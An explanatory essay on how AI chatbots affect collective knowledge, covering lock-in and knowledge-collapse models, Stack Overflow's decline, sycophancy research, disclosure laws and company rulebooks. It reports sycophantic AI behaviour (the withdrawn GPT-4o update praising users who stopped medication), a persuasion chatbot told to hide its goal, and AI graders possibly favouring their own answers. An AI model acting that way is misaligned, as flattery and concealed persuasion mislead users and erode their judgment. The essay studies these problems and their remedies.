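The three neighbours never received new evidence, such as further timings of the hum. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a group can fail to find its mistake even when its members keep gathering evidence. In their model, N − 1 people repeatedly measure a quantity and exchange beliefs with one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong.

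People in the model don't realise that the AI's belief already includes their own, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually learns the truth. Above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the early errors never go away. With 100 people, this happens when the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both just above 0.1.

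The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and the error could be small. The result also depends on the AI giving each person the same weight regardless of the group's size. If it divided a total weight of 1 among 100 people, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the group would learn the truth, as long as nobody gave the AI a weight above 1.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model playing people and another copy playing an authority that summarised their opinions. They used four contentious questions from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and opinions on each ended up bunched near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority, and the same model played every part. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that networks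 of language models reach a consensus that depends surprisingly little on their starting opinions, whereas DeGroot's model predicts a weighted average of them. The agreement may therefore reflect the model's own leanings more than a feedback loop that would trap real people.

The researchers analysed a public collection of about 838,000 conversations between real users and chatbots, measuring how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in people's messages. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three updates to the underlying models. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. People may have written about different things because the new models were good at different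 tasks. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and it concerns what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed.

### Knowledge collapse

People in these models keep gathering information, or at least share what they have. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if AI gives people less reason to gather information.

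Suppose a tenant wants to stop a hum in her kitchen. She reads about compressors, tests her fridge and finds a loose mounting. She now has context-specific knowledge (her own mounting is loose) and general knowledge (how to tell a loose mounting from a failing motor). She may post the general knowledge online, where it could help strangers, though she did the work only to stop the hum. If an AI had told her straight away that the mounting was loose, she would sensibly have skipped the work, and strangers would have learned nothing from her.

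General knowledge in the model also goes out of date. Its stock, X, is a precision, meaning 1 divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. If E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and c is how fast the world changes, then

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + c.

If c = 0.1 and nobody makes an effort, a stock of 5 falls to 3.3 after one period and 2.5 after two. Effort can rebuild it, but people ignore the benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.

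People mostly succeed when they are right about both the general facts and their own case. In an invented example, a person has a 90% chance of being right about the general facts and a 50% chance of being right about her own case, so she succeeds 45% of the time. An accurate AI that raises the 50% to 90% raises her success rate to 81%. But if everyone then makes less effort and the chance of being right about the general facts falls to 40%, her success rate falls to 36%, lower than before the AI arrived. In this way, more accurate advice can leave people worse off in the long run.

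In the full model, welfare at first rises with the AI's accuracy (under a mild technical condition), then falls, because extra accuracy helps less once the advice is good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains.

In the model, whether general knowledge collapses completely depends on how strongly people's effort responds to incentives. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about a third. Below it, a community that starts with any general knowledge eventually settles at a positive level, although better AI lowers that level. Above it, a community with too little general knowledge slides towards none, because having little knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people make less effort and produce less knowledge. If AI accuracy also exceeds a certain level, this happens however much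 the community knew at the start.

### What the collapse depends on

The most extreme result, a collapse, depends on assuming that information about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar give the example of a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. Yet an AI that knows medicine could recommend the right drug, and the patient would recover even if she didn't understand why. The collapse happens only if nobody can use such a ready-made answer.

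In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and nobody has the job of producing general knowledge. Real communities have teachers, editors and retired experts, whom she compares to the grandmothers who help human families survive. Their reward doesn't come from solving their own immediate problems, so AI advice needn't discourage them. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge above zero. The original paper supports this by proving that any steady supply of knowledge from outside has the same effect. But the level could still be very low, and experts may lose interest if nobody asks them anything.

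AI could also be a source of general knowledge. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. These results are available to everyone, but the basic model doesn't include general knowledge that comes from AI.

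In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider the model's most vulnerable assumption to be that AI adds no general knowledge, and they point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. This criticism is fair to the basic version, but the original paper also has an extension in which AI generates knowledge, and it mentions formal proofs as a field where this works well. In the extension, general knowledge never disappears, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Software alone can't verify why a tenant's fridge hums or whether a new medicine works, because somebody has to examine the fridge or the patients.

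Kallel and El Louadi's stronger point is that elasticity may differ between people, though nobody has measured it. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning when AI advice improves, while people who only want a quick fix may stop. They add that AI can make each hour of human effort more useful to others, for instance by helping a programmer turn a one-off repair into clear instructions.

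They also propose testing whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would be a better test of their own simplified account than of the original model, in which the AI's advice about individual cases stays just as accurate but people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

In the original model, sharing discoveries more widely always helps, because each person's effort reaches more people and the larger shared stock of knowledge makes further effort more rewarding. But the returns diminish quickly. In large communities, each doubling of the number of people who share knowledge raises the level of AI accuracy that causes complete collapse by the same modest amount.

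AI may improve the aggregation of knowledge while it gives advice, but this would prevent the loss of general knowledge only if aggregation improved quickly as the advice became more precise. At an elasticity of 5, each extra unit of precision would have to multiply the number of people sharing knowledge by more than about 12.

The paper also derives a policy of suspending AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently capping the advice's accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, calls this policy necessary "in general", but in the model the suspension is necessary only if the stock of knowledge has fallen below the tipping point. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any company would deliberately make its product less accurate, or that governments could agree to require it.

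### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence on whether people contribute less to public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that users asked about 1.34 million questions in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the busiest month, March 2014.

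The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Many users found Stack Overflow unfriendly. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as being closed, getting no response or being voted down without explanation. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) separates ChatGPT's effect from such older causes by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, where it was of little use at the time.

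Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. An unfriendly culture wouldn't explain that timing or pattern. But the comparison ends in mid-2023, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the much larger fall since then.

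A fall in questions needn't mean an equal loss of knowledge, because many questions repeat old ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, 2026) found that easy questions disappeared fastest. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share they classed as advanced rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but advanced questions are a larger share of a much smaller total. If Python questions fell as fast as the site's total did between 2022 and December 2025, the number of advanced ones fell by almost 90%.

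Researchers disagree about who stopped contributing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among beginners and experts, and no significant change in how other users rated the posts. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Burtch and colleagues, found the decline mainly among newer users, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

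In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed people grouped by whether they had mainly asked or answered questions before ChatGPT's release. In the first year after the release, those who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Those who had mainly answered questions gave fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share. This partly undercuts Robbins's hope that dedicated experts will keep contributing, although these experts may have answered less simply because there were fewer questions.

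Kallel and El Louadi point out that the missing questions may also have moved to programmers' private chats or their companies' internal pages. Knowledge that moves there isn't lost, but strangers can't find or correct it. The old answers remain on Stack Overflow, but they increasingly describe out-of-date tools, much as general knowledge ages in the collapse model.

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite research in which views and edits fell more for articles whose content overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's replies. People may be asking a chatbot instead, but these articles may also differ from others in ways that affect their popularity. PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, but that doesn't necessarily mean fewer people are editing it. In interviews, experienced editors described using AI to work on unfamiliar topics, while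 newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's guidelines.

On Reddit, newcomers began to post more in forums about factual subjects, where AI can help them write. The community gained knowledge if they used AI to explain something they had found out themselves, but members may only have read the same answer again from a different user if the post repeated what a chatbot had said.

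## What would protect collective epistemic health?

Nearly every remedy researchers have tested changes one conversation at a time, for instance by making a chatbot agree less or by showing its user a warning. There is little direct evidence on whether that would help a whole community find its errors. Developers have the most reach, because a change to one popular model affects hundreds of millions of people at once. This is also true of harmful changes, such as the OpenAI update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT overly agreeable.

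### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version fuelled users' anger, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes Reddit posts in which the chatbot told people who had stopped taking their medication, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day.

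OpenAI trains its models using scores that combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how that can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.5. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.77. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.60. The two tie at about 29%, so several small changes could each look harmless but together put the flattering reply ahead.

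User approval then misled OpenAI a second time, when it was deciding whether to release the update. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users rate the model well.

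Ignoring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not get rid of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at every major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before developers used any preference data, when the models had learned only to predict text and imitate example replies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Both results make sense if models pick up much of this habit from the example replies, in which case developers would have to check those examples as well as the ratings.

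### Measuring sycophancy and training it down

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how Anthropic measures sycophancy. Software picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A model then rated whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The model classified 9% of all the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

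Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations in which people criticise Claude's first assessment or give many one-sided details. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published rules.

To test the result, Anthropic gave new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model tends to continue the behavior already present in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations and also improved on other subjects. Anthropic points out that much else had changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. Another limitation is that the grader was also Claude.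 Models from one company tend to share mistakes, so the grader may overlook the kinds of flattery it would produce itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recommends auditing such automated judges separately from the preference data and from what a chatbot remembers about its user.

A chatbot can also agree less often without its agreement becoming more useful. In an earlier example, a chatbot agreed with 90% of people who were right and 80% of people who were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.125. If its developer made it withhold half of that agreement at random, the rates would fall to 45% and 40%, but the ratio would not change. Its disagreement would also become nearly worthless as a warning that someone was wrong. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) points to a related danger, that a model trained to be less sycophantic may also fail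 to update on good evidence from its users.

A good test therefore has to count unwarranted disagreement too. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far six models' answers moved when a user leaned one way or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell close to zero when the models were told to first consider how they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training, using separate rewards that included one for resisting pressure and one for being correct. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though the training had not included that kind of pressure.

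### What the companies' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave; OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, which include "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view". Under other rules, the model should express uncertainty and present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. According to *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), the same version allows the model to "politely push back" when a request goes against the user's interests.

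In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, and it counts a deliberately vague answer meant to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company also wants to avoid excessive dependence on AI and a "homogenization of views". It accepts people relying on AI as they rely on a good doctor, provided their trust depends on whether the AI deserves it.

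That last condition is close to what collective epistemic health requires, but writing it down doesn't ensure that a model meets it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, went against OpenAI's own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure compliance using 596 short conversations, each testing one clause of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Instant in 82%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

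These figures cover all the rules, not sycophancy alone, and the test uses simple everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. The older models also predate some of the rules. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading and got the highest score, which might reflect a bias towards answers like its own, although OpenAI checked the grading criteria against human judgments. Outside tests would be more convincing, and one of them, *SpecEval* (2025), reports significant gaps between companies' published rules and their models' behaviour.

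### Do users reward accuracy?

A company may hesitate to make its chatbot more frank if customers dislike the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three different sets of instructions and with none. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy first and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

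| Version of the model | Correct after repeated challenges | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Discussions that left users less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| No instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% |

The four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody challenged their answers, so they differed more in which answers they kept under pressure than in general knowledge. For the second column, Naveed and Fain took 1,591 conflicts from an internet forum and presented each from each party's side. In 63% of cases, both parties received a verdict of not at fault from the strongly sycophantic version.

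In the user study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also least satisfied with the objective version, and trusted it less than the model without instructions. Extra sycophancy did not improve ratings over ordinary behaviour, which is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings on user demand.

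People may still care about accuracy. The users discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and they never saw the tests in the table. The objective version may also have seemed cold. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so they can't tell whether people disliked the tone or the lack of agreement. If it was the tone, people could like a warmer version that was just as accurate. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and which version gave the feedback had no detectable effect on the quality of the final emails. The task, a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, may have been too easy for frank criticism to matter.

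### Changing the conversation

A chatbot can also help people question a belief without giving a verdict of its own. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with one another. Those whose chatbot took the opposing side trusted it less and rated the communication worse, yet they changed their opinions more than the others. A designer who wanted people to reconsider would have chosen the wrong chatbot by relying on user ratings, although a bigger change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement.

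Other designs have less evidence behind them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that a chatbot could interview its users before validating them, but they didn't test this. The chatbot might ask a woman who has quarrelled with her sister how the sister would tell the story. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes interventions, such as a prompt to reconsider, when a user keeps asking for validation.

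Showing sources seems useful mainly when readers open the links to check the claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites studies of news chatbots in which people found a chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive when it confidently presented claims backed by evidence. If readers trust claims that look well sourced without checking them, a chatbot with poor sources may gain as much trust as one with good sources.

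Chatbots would address displacement most directly by encouraging people to talk to one another. Anthropic wants Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned also turning to friends, professionals or other sources. Nobody appears to have tested whether people call a friend when a chatbot suggests it. A trial could assign people to a chatbot with or without such suggestions, then ask a week later whom they had talked to and whether that person had disagreed with them.

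### Labels, warnings and laws

Disclosure has been studied much better, and most of the results are discouraging. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether the message was attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody.

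Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment run the week before with 1,500 British adults, in which a chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no label and by 13.1 when they saw a prominent AI label. The label added almost no information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

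A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and to hide that goal. This group moved by only 6.3 points, argued back more, and thought worse of the campaign. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had made little difference. The instruction to hide the goal may explain why this disclosure had a larger effect, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts. They also didn't examine whether people discounted weak arguments more than strong ones. If people discounted all arguments equally, the disclosure would make them harder to persuade by accurate campaigns as well as misleading ones.

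Warnings about flattery have done less. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version of the banner added that this could harm their relationships. Both versions slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace.

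The paper's title slightly overstates this. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth detecting, and their results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 in how right participants felt. The results do rule out a useful increase in willingness to make peace from the stronger warning. Unlike the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model, someone who reads a banner can't work out which of the replies in front of her is flattering.

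Laws on companion chatbots rely heavily on disclosure. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. New York legislators proposed a bill, S9051B, that would ban AI companion features they consider unsafe for minors.

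The experiments suggest that the notices will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence on belief, though the experiments did not include minors or people who talk to the same companion for hours every day. A notice may still be worth requiring so that nobody mistakes a program for a person. A reminder to take a break instead interrupts the conversation and gives the user a chance to talk to somebody else. Restricting features changes the product itself, so it doesn't depend on users noticing a banner and drawing the right conclusion from it.

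### Norms for people and institutions

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks the deeper problem would remain even if chatbots were always right. The argument depends on reflective knowledge, which means having a true belief together with access to good reasons for it. In Hila's view, people have a duty, within their own areas of competence, to understand why a claim counts as true or, where they can't, to keep evaluating how reliable their source is. For example, an electrician should understand why a loose mounting makes a fridge hum, while his customer needs only good reason to trust him.

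According to Hila, a language model can pass on information reliably, but people must already have worked out the reasons for it. The more reliable the model is, the less incentive people have to understand anything themselves. If electricians repairing a fridge also just repeat what a chatbot tells them, the customer is no longer relying, even indirectly, on anyone who understands the fridge. This resembles the knowledge collapse in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, except that understanding disappears instead of effort.

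Hila proposes norms at three levels: guidelines for individuals, frameworks for institutions, and binding duties that organisations or legislatures impose. For example, a hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. That would preserve an independent opinion and let the hospital find out later whether the doctors or the AI were right more often. No trial has tested the proposal as a whole, and following the norms would take time, which people often use chatbots to save.

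Individuals already have some defenses against sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who watched for flattering words, wrote standing instructions against sycophancy or switched to another system. Bhalla and Gligorić's results suggest that such instructions may help only somewhat. Forming a view before asking is also sensible, but telling the chatbot that view gives it something to agree with. A user can avoid this by writing her guess on paper and then asking a neutral question, so that neither the guess nor the chatbot's answer influences the other.

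Being corrected by a chatbot probably won't teach people these habits. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that the conversations reduced people's false beliefs but produced no lasting improvement in their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

A chatbot that agrees less with its users needs some basis for disagreeing, and its developer largely determines that basis. If the chatbot is wrong, it pushes everyone who asks toward the same error. But a chatbot that never corrects anyone can also do harm, because it supports whatever people already believe.

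A chatbot can sometimes avoid taking sides. Anthropic counts it as sycophancy when Claude tells someone that her partner is "definitely gaslighting" her after hearing only her side. The remedy is for Claude to point out that it has heard only one account. For claims about vaccines or elections, where there is evidence to weigh, companies and their critics have proposed several approaches.

Neutrality is one protection. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate throughout. Someone still has to judge where a consensus exists, and Anthropic doesn't leave that entirely to the authorities. It wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. This could help people discover an official mistake, but it gives the judgment to a model trained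 by a private company.

OpenAI puts more weight on user choice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality" on a very broad scale. Users can override the rule against sycophancy in the February 2025 Model Spec. This respects adults who want encouragement and know they are getting it, but it least protects someone in a delusional spiral, who may be the most likely to turn off a chatbot's objections. Anthropic lets users ask for brutally harsh feedback but treats honesty as close to an absolute rule.

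Transparency would let outsiders see what a company has decided and object. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes Anthropic's openness but finds it incomplete (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He notes that the constitution gives little detail on how Anthropic uses it in training, and that it doesn't address possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to earning the public's trust. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions that companies should have to answer, including whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when users send more messages.

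Published rules also leave out the instructions that businesses give a model when they build products on it. Anthropic lets these businesses keep their instructions confidential, as long as Claude doesn't deny having any, and lets them turn off balanced perspectives for purposes such as debate practice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, seeing instructions of this kind made people more careful.

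Having many AI systems could also help, by keeping any one company's idea of an error from prevailing everywhere. This works only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes, and leading models often make the same ones. It also works badly if people choose the chatbot that shares their politics, as some users of Grok and Perplexity may already do. Competing chatbots would be a better check if people saw them disagree, for example when two of them give opposite verdicts under the same public post. Readers would then know that at least one verdict is wrong and have a reason to look for evidence from other sources.
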